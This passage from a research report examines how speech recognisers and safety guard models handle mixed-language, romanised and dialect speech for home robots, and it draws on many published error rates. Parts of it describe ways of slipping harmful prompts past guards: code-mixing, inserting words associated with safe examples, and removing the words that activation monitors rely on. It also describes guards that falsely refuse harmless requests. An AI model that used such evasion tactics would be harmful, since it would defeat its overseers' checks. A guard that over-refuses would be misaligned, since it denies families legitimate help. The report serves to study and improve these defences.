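Kellert and colleagues trained an open model called MOSS further on 15.6 hours of similar lessons, which reduced its error rate from 26.5% to 16.4%. Adding other collections, including bilingual conversations that Deuchar helped to record, never produced better results than the lessons alone. This suggests that a robot maker could gain more from a few hours of recordings from real kitchens than from a large amount of mixed-language speech from elsewhere. However, the same training reduced Whisper's error rate only from 34.5% to 32.3%.

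### When a recogniser barely knows one of the languages

Yoruba, a West African language, has tens of millions of speakers but is low-resource, meaning that little text or speech is available for training. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Okocha and Grant (2026) tested eleven systems on 2,000 short English-Yoruba recordings, which averaged between two and three language switches each.

Parakeet, a dedicated recogniser, and Kimi-Audio, an audio language model, tied for the best result, with word error rates of 66.1% and 66.2%. Kimi-Audio did better on the first word after a switch between languages, getting 66.8% of these words wrong compared with Parakeet's 68.9%. This difference is statistically reliable and doesn't show in the overall error rates, but two points would hardly change what a family experiences.

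The gap is larger when errors are counted separately for each language. The eight systems that transcribed properly got 33% to 46% of English words wrong and at least 96.6% of Yoruba words. They got the first word wrong at 95% to 100% of switches into Yoruba, compared with 40% to 53% of switches back into English. A system's overall error rate was almost no guide to how well it handled Yoruba.

Suppose a parent calls out "Má touch the stove" (don't touch the stove). The only Yoruba word, "má", is the one that forbids the action. A recogniser with these error rates would very probably miss or garble it, but would have a fair chance of transcribing "touch the stove" correctly.

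Automatic language detection would not help much either. It lowered Whisper's error on Yoruba words from 98.9% to 96.6%, but raised it on English words from 36.8% to 46.0%. Errors also increased with the share of Yoruba, from about 42% of words in mostly English recordings to about 83% in mostly Yoruba ones, so an older relative who speaks mainly Yoruba would be misheard most often.

Recognisers can also lose the English words in mixed-language speech. *AfriSwitch* (2026) describes a Swahili recording in which the speaker used the English phrase "plaster work" three times. The recogniser, Omnilingual, produced a fluent Swahili sentence without the phrase. *WaxalNet* (2026) reports that in Yoruba speech, one model deletes the English word "market", while Whisper may respell it as "maketi". The respelling would be easier for a planner to repair, since the word is still in the transcript.

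### Languages with different scripts

Mixed speech is harder to transcribe when the languages use different writing systems. *CS-FLEURS* (Yan, Hamed and colleagues, 2025) provides test sets for 113 language pairs, most of them with synthetic voices. For 14 of the pairs, bilingual people read the sentences aloud. On these readings, Whisper's character error rate, which counts errors by letter instead of by word, was 7.3% for pairs that share a script, such as Spanish-English, and 32.3% for pairs that do not, such as Hindi-English.

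Yan and colleagues suggest that Whisper has trouble switching scripts within a single transcript. Some of the gap may be only spelling, since a recogniser that writes "stove" in Hindi letters gets every character wrong but the word right. Such differences had a large effect in CoSE-E, where Gemini wrote Mandarin in traditional characters and the reference used simplified ones. Converting the characters to match cut Gemini's word error rate from 16.7% to 9.0% and left its answer error rate unchanged.

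Whisper did better when it translated the mixed speech directly into English. On the read sentences, its translations were even better than those of single-language speech, probably because many of the words were already English. A robot with an English-language planner might therefore do better to skip the transcript in the original languages. But a bad translation also reads fluently, and a filter that receives only the English can't check it against the original words.

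### Dialect, accent and age

Speech recognisers can also perform poorly for people who speak only one language. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine recognisers on about 43,000 English recordings. The table gives word error rates for two of them. In the rows on US speakers, echo and noise, everyone read from the same set of sentences, so differences in vocabulary cannot explain the gaps between groups.

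| Speakers or conditions | Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| All US speakers, clean audio | 4.7% | 7.8% |
| White US speakers | 2.8% | 9.4% |
| Black US speakers | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| All US speakers, strong echo | 5.0% | 8.4% |
| All US speakers, noise as loud as the voice | 7.4% | 12.1% |
| Indian-accented English, clean audio | 7.8% | 19.0% |

Black speakers had the highest error rate with all nine recognisers. Qwen3-ASR had the lowest error rate for Black speakers but the widest relative gap, because its error rate for white speakers was so low. So a maker could choose the most accurate recogniser for everyone, and one family could still have three times as many errors as its neighbours.

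About half of Whisper's errors on Indian accents were added words, and some of these made a new sentence. In one recording, Whisper transcribed "grow sea monkeys" as "go and see what happens". For a robot, an invented phrase can be worse than missing words, because it may contain an action that nobody asked for.

Accent and language mixing are separate problems, although they often occur together. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Code-switching Speech Recognition Under the Lens*, used synthetic Mandarin-English speech to vary accent and wording independently, and found that wording and grammar affected recognition more than accent did. Collecting recordings of more accents would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

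Dialect can be a bigger obstacle where it differs a lot from the standard language. Mansoor and colleagues note that Arabic dialects remain much harder for recognisers than Modern Standard Arabic. When they gave each system the code for the speaker's region, where the provider offered one, the results barely changed. A family in Cairo could therefore gain little from choosing "Arabic (Egypt)" in a menu.

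The evidence on age is less consistent. Ginjala and colleagues found that the age group with the most errors changed with the type of recogniser. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) compared models that write down speech sounds. It found a clear effect for the youngest speakers in recordings of African American English, a small one for people aged 42 to 54 in another collection, and no significant effect in a third. These results do not support a general rule such as "older people are harder to recognise", and we can infer little from them about a five-year-old shouting across a kitchen. A robot maker would need to test the recogniser it uses with children and people in their eighties.

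### Noise, pauses and quiet voices

According to the table, steady noise and echo are a smaller problem than one might expect, at least for a good recogniser processing English speech. But noise affects some accents more than others. With moderate noise, Qwen3-ASR's error rate rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents and fell slightly for Canadian accents.

Pauses caused more trouble for some systems. When Ginjala and colleagues inserted silence equal to a quarter of each recording's length, the error rate of Whisper's small version roughly quadrupled for African accents but barely changed for Canadian ones. Someone who stops mid-order to search for a word creates a similar silence, and people speaking their weaker language probably do this more often.

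The systems differ even more on whispered speech. In tests by Mansoor and colleagues, Zoom's recogniser and one of OpenAI's had error rates of 7.4% and 7.3% on English in a quiet room, but 34.7% and 8.8% on whispered English. One person read all of these messages, but a check with 107 other speakers showed the same divide, with four systems losing 7% to 31% of whispered words and six losing under 2%.

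Sometimes the errors start before the audio reaches the recogniser. Many devices first run a small program that removes silence. In one experiment, adding such a program in front of Whisper raised its error rate on whispers from 10.1% to 51.4%, because the program treated much of the whispering as silence. If a grandmother whispers a warning beside a sleeping baby, the program could remove half of it before the recogniser receives it.

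Most tests with noise or whispering used English, while most tests of mixed-language speech used clear audio. A noisy kitchen where people mix two languages combines both difficulties, and adding the two increases in errors would give only a guess at their combined effect.

### Which lost word is the dangerous one?

*SITAR* (2026), which proposes a new way of scoring transcripts, gives an example in which a single missing word reverses a decision. A speaker says "I have decided not to take the 9:40 flight", and the transcript reads "I have decided to take the 9:40 flight".

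The grandmother's order works in the same way. Each of these transcripts of "No prendas la stove" has one error in four words, so each has a word error rate of 25%:

| Transcript | What survives | What a robot could make of it |
|---|---|---|
| No prendas la estufa | Everything | Leave the stove off |
| Prendas la stove | The action and the appliance | Turn the stove on |
| No la stove | The prohibition and the appliance | Do something, or stop doing something, with the stove |
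| No prendas la | The prohibition and the action | Leave some appliance off |

Only the loss of "no" reverses the meaning. The other two losses leave a gap that a planner could detect, either the missing verb in "No la stove" or the missing noun after "la".

Spanish also offers some protection against a lost "no". If a recogniser drops the "no" from "no prendas la stove" ("don't turn on the stove"), the verb still has the ending of a prohibition, because a familiar order to turn the stove on would use "prende". A careful planner could treat "prendas la stove" as suspicious and ask. Formal Spanish lacks this protection, because "prenda la stove" is an ordinary order to turn the stove on. English lacks it too, because removing "don't" from "Don't turn on the stove" leaves an ordinary order. In Egyptian Arabic, a recogniser would have to miss both particles around the verb to lose the prohibition.

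The error rates above do not count negations separately, so it is hard to say how often recognisers lose a "no". Short grammatical words are at risk, however. In *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026), 41% of the words that a recogniser replaced were function words, such as pronouns and articles. Nouns and verbs made up just over a quarter, and only 7.5% of those noun and verb replacements kept the original meaning. A misheard "stove" is therefore more likely to become something like "estuve" (Spanish for "I was") than "estufa" (Spanish for "stove").

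The effect of a lost word also depends on what the robot is already doing. The grandmother's robot was about to light the burner. If it hears only "No prendas la" and carries on because it cannot tell which appliance she means, the dishcloth burns just as it would if the "no" had been lost. If the recogniser drops "stove" from "Apaga la stove" (turn off the stove), the robot may do nothing and leave the burner on.

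## Do safety filters recognise a dangerous request in a mixed language or dialect?

Guard models usually miss more dangerous requests when the requests aren't in standard English. Mixing two languages adds little to the average miss rate, but writing a language in an unfamiliar script can double it. Some guards instead block harmless requests in certain languages and dialects. Most of the tests used typed prompts meant for chatbots, image generators or software agents, so their percentages don't reliably predict how often a home robot would make these errors.

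### What guards catch in plain English

Guards respond mostly to how openly a request states its harm. In Karne and Balaji's kitchen tests, three guards caught nearly all the bluntly harmful instructions but at most 6% of those that only implied harm, while human annotators caught 82% of the latter. Intermediate instructions stated the harmful result as a fact without saying that the speaker wanted it. Llama Guard 3 flagged 33% of these and the other two guards flagged at most 2%, while the annotators recognised 96%.

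The annotators also wrongly saw harm in 10% of the harmless instructions. gpt-oss-safeguard, a newer type of guard from OpenAI that reasons about a written policy before giving its verdict, flagged at most 2% of the instructions whose harm was only implied, far fewer than the annotators did.

All these figures depend on a threshold. A guard gives each request a score for how likely it is to be unsafe, and the designer chooses the score at which a request counts as flagged. Karne and Balaji began with ordinary chatbot messages, setting each threshold so that the guard flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless ones. They then used 71 harmless robot instructions instead and made the guards progressively stricter. The table gives the share of implied-harm runs in which the robot still finished the task with no flag raised:

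| Harmless robot instructions flagged | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 75% | 58% | 90% |
| 2.8% | 70% | 50% | 61% |
| 5.6% | 65% | 33% | 54% |
| 9.9% | 62% | 13% | 33% |

Qwen3Guard gains most from a stricter threshold and Llama Guard 3 gains little. WildGuard has the lowest figure in every row. The left-hand column may understate how often harmless instructions are flagged, because people often give reasons for what they ask. At the strictest setting, Qwen3Guard flagged 13 of the 51 harmless instructions that came with a reason (about a quarter). All these figures are rough, because with only 71 instructions, each one changes the rate by 1.4 points.

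### Why a guard may lean on familiar words

A guard learns from labelled examples. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes the process for a guard that covers 46 languages. The developers started with a general language model and trained it on about 1.2 million requests, each with the correct label. For each request, training reduces this quantity:

loss = −log(probability that the model gives to the correct label)

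The training loss is large when the filter is confidently wrong and almost zero when it is confidently right. It doesn't measure whether the filter understands a request's harmful purpose, so the filter can lower its loss just by reacting to words that appear mainly in harmful examples. HaloGuard's developers tried to prevent this by pairing harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic and with similar vocabulary. After training, they set a separate threshold for each type of harm.

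In *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) looked for such shortcuts in existing guards. In WildGuard's training data, the items most closely tied to the "safe" label were the question mark and the words "I", "What", "How" and "can". Safe examples were often questions, and harmful ones were often commands. The researchers then made meaningless lists of words that were common in harmful examples. WildGuard and another guard, NemoGuard, generally rejected more of these lists as they grew longer. When the researchers added words common in safe examples to 683 harmful prompts, more of the prompts passed, up to 135 for NemoGuard and 20 for WildGuard.

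This could be a problem for a robot, because people phrase most household requests as commands. A guard that treats questions as safe might rate "Turn off the stove" as more dangerous than "Can you turn off the stove?" Karne and Balaji saw no sign of this at the chatbot thresholds, where no guard flagged a harmless instruction. But the effect could appear at a stricter threshold, and it could then depend on whether the speech recogniser writes a question mark.

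Removing the shortcut can also make a guard miss more harmful prompts. Tasawong and colleagues estimated how much of WildGuard's score came from harm-related words alone and subtracted that part. The share of flagged prompts that were harmful rose from 69.2% to 75.0%, but the share of harmful prompts that WildGuard caught fell from 93.6% to 86.3%. Familiar words are often good evidence of harm, so guards learn to use them.

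Monitors that read a model's internal activations can also depend on particular words. In *The Illusion of Intent*, such monitors scored a perfect 1.0 at separating harmful from harmless prompts, but below 0.10 after the researchers removed the telltale words. Random guessing would score 0.5.

A request in another language may contain none of the words that a safety filter relies on, and the filter will tend to miss harm if it has learned little about the new words. If the language or script appeared mainly in harmful training examples, the filter may instead flag harmless requests. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes this problem as a shortcut from script to label, in which non-Latin letters alone raise the harm score.

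### One request in three written forms

Bangla, which roughly 250 million people speak, provides the most detailed evidence on written forms. Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *BanglaShield*, collected 10,245 prompts from six sources and used the sources' own categories to sort them into safe, offensive, harmful and severe. They then produced each prompt in three forms:

- Bangla script, as in the source.
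- Code-mixed text, in which a program replaced about 40% of the words with English, Hindi or Urdu ones.
- Romanised text, with the Bangla words spelled in Latin letters.

They tested six general language models and three guard models on 2,049 of the prompts, of which 1,351 were unsafe. They also trained a small classifier of their own, also called BanglaShield, on other prompts from the collection. The table gives miss rates, with three of the six language models shown separately:

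| System | Bangla script | Code-mixed | Romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six language models, average | 47.0% | 49.1% | 63.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 47.4% | 47.3% | 49.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.8% | 37.7% | 54.4% |
| Command A+ | 49.2% | 57.9% | 87.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% |
| BanglaShield classifier | 0.7% | 1.0% | 0.4% |

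IndicGuard, which was built for Indian languages, did better than any general language model in Bangla script but worse than most of them in romanised text. Llama Guard 3 seems to improve on romanised text, but it caught more unsafe prompts mainly because it flagged more prompts overall, and its false refusals rose from 1.0% to 19.8%.

The "unsafe" prompts include insults that ask for nothing, which a robot could ignore without much risk, so the severe requests matter more. PolyGuard missed 16.2% of the severe requests in Bangla script, 18.6% when code-mixed and 44.5% when romanised. Even for these requests, changing the alphabet raised the miss rate far more than adding a second language.

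The small classifier's results look almost too good, partly because its test prompts came from the same six sources as its training prompts. Of the 698 safe test prompts, 576 were product complaints that Kabir and colleagues had turned into customer-support requests using fixed templates, which a classifier can learn to recognise. But the classifier also did better than the general models on harder material. On prompts based on Bangladeshi court records and news reports, it chose the right one of the four labels 84.3% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the general models. With 237 million parameters, it is also less than a hundredth of Gemma 4's size, which would help on a robot with limited computing power, although nobody has shown that it would recognise a dangerous kitchen command.

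A robot's planner could judge each request itself instead of relying on a separate guard. Kabir and colleagues simulated this for chat responses by making each language model refuse any request it had labelled harmful or severe. In Bangla script, this reduced the share of harmful and severe requests that the models helped with from 35.8% to 30.2%. Putting a separate guard, IndicGuard, in front of the models cut it to 16.5%, but IndicGuard also blocked 63% of the merely offensive prompts, most of which deserved an answer.

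### The recogniser decides which script the guard sees

When someone speaks Bangla to a home robot, the speech recogniser determines the script of the text that the safety filter checks. If someone in a Bangla-English home says "Stove on koro na" (don't turn on the stove), one recogniser might write the whole sentence in Bangla script, another might put only "stove on" in Latin letters, and a third might romanise everything. A recogniser that tends to translate, as Whisper does with some mixed speech, might produce an English sentence.

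If PolyGuard's miss rates carried over to speech, choosing a recogniser that romanises Bangla would nearly double the share of unsafe requests the guard missed, from 32.7% to 60.4%. A routine recogniser update could have the same effect without any change to the guard. An English translation might be easier for the guard to classify, but only if the translation kept what made the request dangerous.

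Romanised Bangla is difficult partly because it has no standard spelling and uses the same letters for sounds that the Bangla alphabet distinguishes. In the mother's order, "koro na" is a prohibition. With a slightly different vowel in the verb, the phrase becomes a plea, roughly "do it, won't you?" Latin spelling usually loses this difference, which careful Bangla spelling preserves. The planner therefore might not be able to determine from a transcript in Latin letters whether she wants the stove on or off, even if the recogniser identified every sound correctly.

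Kabir and colleagues used clean text, so their miss rates do not include speech recognition errors. A speech recogniser could add to the misses by garbling the dangerous word, or reduce them by replacing an unfamiliar word with a standard one. Measuring the effect would require playing spoken requests to a particular recogniser and giving its transcripts to a particular guard.

### Why mixing often costs less than the language itself

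In the Bangla test, the language models missed an average of 47.0% of unsafe prompts in plain Bangla script, and code-mixing raised that rate by only 2.1 points. The test had no English version of the same prompts, so we can't tell how much of the 47.0% comes from Bangla and how much from the difficulty of the requests.

One likely reason for the small penalty is that mixing leaves much of the sentence unchanged. In the code-mixed prompts, about 60% of the words stayed in Bangla script, while romanisation changed the form of every word. A request also tends to contain several clues to its purpose, so a guard can miss one and still react to another.

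Guards are trained on a lot of English, but the evidence is mixed on whether English words in a mixed-language request help them recognise danger. Kabir and colleagues found that inserting Hindi or Urdu words lowered the language models' accuracy by about as much as inserting English ones. For speech, however, *SpeechJBB* (Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani, 2026) found that nine audio language models refused on average 81.5% of harmful requests in one language, 79.3% in mixes with English and 69.8% in mixes without it.

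The averages also hide large changes for individual requests. All six language models recognised one severe prompt as unsafe in Bangla script, but five labelled its code-mixed version safe. In a household, the outcome may depend on which word is in the other language. Kabir and colleagues' program picked words without regard to grammar, whereas families often insert an English noun, such as "stove", into a sentence whose verb and "not" come from the home language. If the harm lies in the verb, recognising the English noun will not help the filter much.

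Real mixed prompts are available from a project on image generators. For Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Going PLACES*, participants at four universities in Ghana, Nigeria and India wrote prompts that led to harmful or culturally offensive pictures. The researchers took the code-mixed prompts, translated the non-English parts into English and ran two filters on both versions:

| Filter's verdicts | ShieldGemma | Perspective API |
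|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in English, safe when code-mixed | 2.13% | 5.27% |
| Safe in English, unsafe when code-mixed | 1.57% | 4.97% |
| Unsafe in both | 3.33% | 15.66% |
| Safe in both | 92.97% | 74.10% |

The 2.13% is a small share of all prompts, but it is about 39% of the prompts that ShieldGemma flagged in English. Rastogi and colleagues conclude that mixing languages can get a prompt past a filter. That is true of individual prompts, but almost as many went the other way, from unflagged in English to flagged when code-mixed. ShieldGemma flagged 5.46% of the prompts in English and 4.90% when code-mixed, while Perspective API flagged 20.93% and 20.63%.

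Mixing languages mainly made the filters less consistent, rather than more lenient. One filter flagged a prompt containing "mosque" but passed the same prompt with "masjid". In another case, the verdict on a prompt about a man holding a rope changed from harmless to unsafe when "rope" was in Hausa. The comparison does not show which verdicts were right, and automatic translation may have changed some of the prompts. Inconsistency is still a nuisance for a family, because a robot could accept an order in one mixture of languages and refuse the same order in another.

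### Changing only the language of the request

A robot's filter could check each planned action against the original request, instead of checking the request alone, as some guards for software agents already do. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested 19 of these guards on 1,220 recorded steps from tasks such as banking and travel booking. They translated the user's request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili or Amharic and left everything else unchanged, including the proposed action. Any change in a guard's decisions beyond its usual variation must therefore come from the language of the request.

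Size mattered a good deal:

- The most capable models moved by about one percentage point at most.
- Open models with 12 to 30 billion parameters tended to block more harmless steps. One of them, Nemotron 3.5 30B, blocked 5.0 points more with Amharic requests than with English ones.
- Every significant fall in detection occurred in a guard with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Nemotron Nano 9B caught 7.4 points fewer unsafe steps with Amharic requests.

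The effect was also larger for rarer languages. Among nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, translation into French changed 1.5% of verdicts beyond normal noise, Turkish 3.1% and Amharic 4.4%. Rewording the request in English had less effect than translation. A robot that runs a small guard on its own computer, to save time or protect privacy, would be using the kind most likely to miss unsafe steps.

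Guards trained specifically to judge agents were the most sensitive to language, but translation did not always make them worse. ShieldAgent's false refusals fell by about 4 to 8 points in every translated language.

The average changes were only a few points, but a handful of requests caused most of them. On one Turkish request, the share of steps blocked by a guard called TS-Guard rose from 12% to 92%. A family that habitually used such a phrase would find it almost impossible to get the robot to do a particular chore, even though the manufacturer's average score would barely change.

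Demirkiran and Ernstberger plausibly attribute the extra changes to a language mismatch. Most occurred at steps where the agent's notes restated the original request in English, so the guard was comparing a request in one language with notes in another. A home robot could easily create the same mismatch if its planner wrote English notes about a Bangla order.

Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most stable guard, gave the same verdict on every step when Demirkiran and Ernstberger withheld the user's request, so on this test its verdicts did not depend on the user's words. Translating the request therefore does not affect it. But this also suggests that such a guard might fail to flag a robot that is about to light the stove after the grandmother has said "No prendas la stove", because lighting a stove is normal for a cooking robot.

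*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which tested chat models more broadly, also reports that safeguards tend to be slightly weaker outside English, and that the size of the gap varies with the type of harm. The much higher miss rates in the Bangla test are probably due partly to its harder prompts and its inclusion of written forms that most multilingual tests leave out.

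### False refusals by language

The rate of false refusals can also vary enormously between languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives both error rates for two versions of its guard, one with 0.8 billion parameters and one with 4 billion:

| Languages | False refusals, 0.8B | Misses, 0.8B | False refusals, 4B | Misses, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
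| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic-script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |

The smaller guard blocked about two-thirds of harmless prompts in Indic and Southeast Asian languages, yet still missed more harmful prompts in those languages than in English. Moving the threshold cannot fix both problems at once. The larger version blocked somewhat fewer harmless prompts but missed more harmful ones in both groups.

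The developers attribute the higher number of false refusals in Indic and Southeast Asian languages to a shortage of harmful training examples, which made up 28.7% of the Indic data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, compared with 45.4% of the English data. But the share was even lower for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, at 25.4%, and those languages had about as many false refusals as English, which counts against that explanation. Script alone doesn't explain the pattern either, since Arabic-script languages were also close to English.

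These percentages are not reliable predictions for home use. Everyday orders would probably cause fewer false refusals, because many of the harmless prompts in HaloGuard's data deliberately resemble harmful ones. Results for mixed-language sentences could also differ, because every translated training example was in a single language, and the developers say that mixtures such as Hindi-English are only partly covered.

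The Bangla test found nearly the opposite problem, although Bangla is also an Indic language. The six language models flagged at most 4.3% of safe prompts in any written form, but missed roughly half of the unsafe ones. The safe prompts were mostly product complaints, which are easy to recognise as harmless. Even so, the contrast suggests that whether a guard is too lax or too strict in a less well covered language depends on the guard, its threshold and the examples in the test.

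Blocking a warning can be dangerous, while other false refusals are usually just inconvenient. The grandmother might tell the robot not to light the burner because the dishcloth will catch fire. If the guard blocks the whole message because it mentions fire, the planner never receives her instruction, and a robot that is already making dinner may light the burner. A count of false refusals would give this error the same weight as a refusal to fetch a towel.

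### Dialects and the filters that over-flag them

The longest record of unequal false refusals concerns African American English, in filters for social media posts. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes two studies from 2019. Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate-speech collections were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five collections of tweets and found racial bias in all of them.

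Part of the problem came from the people who labelled the examples. When Sap and colleagues told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators became significantly less likely to call it offensive. In later work, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A guard trained on such labels also learns the annotators' mistakes.

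The bias persists in widely used software. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that the model toxic-bert scored African American English as 1.8 times more toxic on average than standard American English. Ghimire argues that the greater harm comes from the threshold. A platform that removes every post above a certain score will remove more posts in the higher-scoring dialect, even though it appears to treat everyone alike.

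Newer evidence shows that dialect can push filters in either direction. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, translated 4,616 standard English prompts for image generators into five other varieties of English and ran several text filters on them. The table compares the false refusals of one open filter, NSFW-T, with the misses of OpenAI's moderation tool:

| Variety of English | False refusals, NSFW-T | Misses, OpenAI moderation |
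|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 70.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 73.1% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 71.8% |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 21.3% | 71.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 70.2% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 74.6% |

NSFW-T blocked harmless prompts in Chicano English almost three times as often as those in standard English, but it blocked harmless prompts in Jamaican English only about half as often. OpenAI's tool almost never blocked a harmless prompt in any variety, but it missed slightly more harmful prompts in most of the dialects than in standard English. It missed many harmful prompts in every variety, probably because the test covered 14 kinds of risky image and many of the prompts describe a scene without asking for anything forbidden.

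The NSFW-T filter was reacting to features of the dialects themselves rather than to unusual spelling alone. Kim and colleagues tested this by adding typing errors to standard prompts until a language model's internal representation had shifted as far as it did for the dialect version. The errors left the filter's false refusals almost unchanged. A similar filter that they trained only on standard English also began to over-flag harmless dialect prompts.

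OpenAI's tool had the same weakness in other languages. Its miss rate rose from 68.1% in standard German to 75.9% in Bavarian, and from 72.3% in Modern Standard Arabic to 74.8% in Egyptian Arabic, the variety people in Cairo would speak to a robot. The 2.5-point increase for Egyptian Arabic was much smaller than the increase from romanising Bangla.

A language model translated all the dialect prompts, and native speakers did not check them. Some may exaggerate the dialect, which could set off a filter more easily than ordinary speech would. The filters also screened for content such as sexual or violent images, not physical hazards such as a hot pan near a child. The results show that a filter can penalise a dialect, but not how often a robot's filter would do so.

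The speech recogniser may write "turnin' on" as "turning on", removing the spelling that a filter reacts to, which could prevent false refusals for some speakers. But Ginjala and colleagues found that recognisers make more errors for Black American speakers, and one of those errors could remove the word that makes a request dangerous or the "don't" that makes it safe. Typed tests cannot measure which effect would be larger.

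## How uneven is language coverage on platforms and in home devices?

Social media companies have filtered posts from real users for years, so their record gives some idea of how a robot's filter might perform outside a laboratory. Their moderation is very uneven between languages and between dialects of the same language. Home devices are harder to judge because their makers have published far less about where their safety features work.

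### What users of four languages experienced

The most detailed evidence comes from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US non-profit. Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025), in *Content Moderation in the Global South*, describe its 18-month comparison of four low-resource languages:

- Maghrebi Arabic, the dialects of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia.
- Kiswahili (also called Swahili), in Kenya and Tanzania.
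- Tamil, in India and Sri Lanka.
- Quechua, a group of indigenous languages, in Peru, Ecuador and Bolivia.

The team interviewed 69 people, including moderators, company staff and content creators, and held roundtables with 39 language-technology experts. They also surveyed 562 frequent social media users:

| Language | Had a post removed or restricted | Worried about removals | Worried about hate speech |
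|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 58% | 78% | 82% |
| Quechua | 42% | 69% | 77% |
| Maghrebi Arabic | 41% | 62% | 77% |
| Kiswahili | 22% | 50% | 76% |

Many respondents worried that platforms both left harmful posts up and took harmless ones down. The equivalent errors in a robot's safety filter would be allowing harmful commands (misses) and refusing harmless ones (false refusals).

Local partner organisations circulated the survey, and respondents described their own removals. Nobody checked whether the posts had broken the rules, so the percentages are not error rates. About two-thirds of the Tamil speakers who had lost posts thought the platform wanted to silence their opinions, while Kiswahili speakers more often said they had violated its standards. Some of the gap between 58% and 22% may therefore reflect what people post about rather than how well the filters handle each language.

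### What the companies said

Meta, X and YouTube apply mostly the same rules everywhere. Company staff told Elswah and her co-authors that uniform rules are easier to apply to billions of posts, treat users equally and make it harder for governments to demand exceptions. TikTok adapts some rules to each region. For example, it allowed Kenyans to post about khat, a plant chewed as a stimulant, but removed similar videos from Tanzania.

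This choice matters less for a robot. People in different countries disagree about khat, but a dishcloth on a lit burner is a fire hazard everywhere, so a robot maker can use much the same safety rules in every country. Recognising that a command would break one of those rules, in each language, is harder.

Social media companies often gave little attention to tailoring enforcement to individual languages. A policy lead at one US company said its team considered this only during a crisis or under government pressure. When language did come up, staff relied on machine translation. Platforms also said that automated tools were difficult and expensive to build for languages with so little training data.

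Moderation rules can fail when a company translates them without adapting them, as happened with Quechua. Former moderators described policies translated from English into Spanish and then into Quechua, with lists of offensive terms that meant little to Quechua speakers. Some harmful posts stayed up because their wording had no Spanish equivalent, so the moderators could not cite a rule the posts broke. A robot maker could make the same mistake by translating an English list of dangerous commands and leaving out the words families use for their own stoves, fuels and tools.

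### Who reviews which dialect?

Platforms usually have software check posts first and send uncertain cases to human reviewers. These reviewers often work for outside contractors, which did not reliably assign them posts in dialects they understood.

For an earlier part of the CDT project, Elswah (2024), in *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media*, interviewed six current and former moderators, six people from company policy, safety or research teams, and two digital rights advocates. She also surveyed 111 users and ran five focus groups. Moderators at TikTok and Meta received posts from anywhere in the Arab world, whatever dialect the moderators spoke. They had to pass a dialect test during training, but moderators in the wider project described it as easy. One moderator blamed most mistakes on poor understanding of the language.

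Elswah gives the example of the word "qar'a", which means a bottle of water in Algeria and a pumpkin in Tunisia. A kitchen robot that used the wrong meaning could put a plastic bottle in the oven, even if neither the speaker nor the speech recogniser had made an error.

Contractors handled the other languages in similar ways:

- Kenyans did most of the Kiswahili moderation, including posts from Tanzania.
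- Quechua moderators covered varieties that differ sharply from each other, and also reviewed Spanish posts from across South America.
- Some moderators in the Tamil study received posts that software had translated into English, without learning what the original language was.

A moderator who suspected that a word meant something else in another country would have had little time to check. A TikTok moderator reviewed about 170 videos a day, with between 20 seconds and a minute for each. Other moderators handled 700 to 1,000 items a day.

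JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, relies mainly on people instead of software to moderate posts. It gives moderators posts in their native language and takes account of each country's laws and customs. Elswah and her co-authors report high user satisfaction, but JamiiForums has only three million users, and they doubt that the method would work for a much larger platform.

### Mixed and romanised writing

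A platform has to identify a post's language before judging whether the post is harmful, and mixed-language posts make that first step harder. *Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025) draws on interviews with 22 researchers and developers who work on language tools or harmful-content detection, mostly for the same four languages. Elswah worked on both projects, so their findings are not fully independent.

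The developers described several ways in which language identification fails:

- Tools for collecting posts often labelled romanised or mixed text as English because it used Latin letters.
- Other tools confused Tamil-English with Kannada-English or Telugu-English, since the three Indian languages share many word roots.
- Tools also confused Arabic with Farsi and Urdu, which use similar scripts.

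Errors in language identification carry over into later steps. If software labels a romanised Tamil post as English, the platform may send it to an English filter and then to a moderator who does not know Tamil. One company tried to match posts to people who knew the language, but its language identification was too poor. A robot's speech recogniser can cause the same problem if it gives a whole sentence a single language label, as Whisper does.

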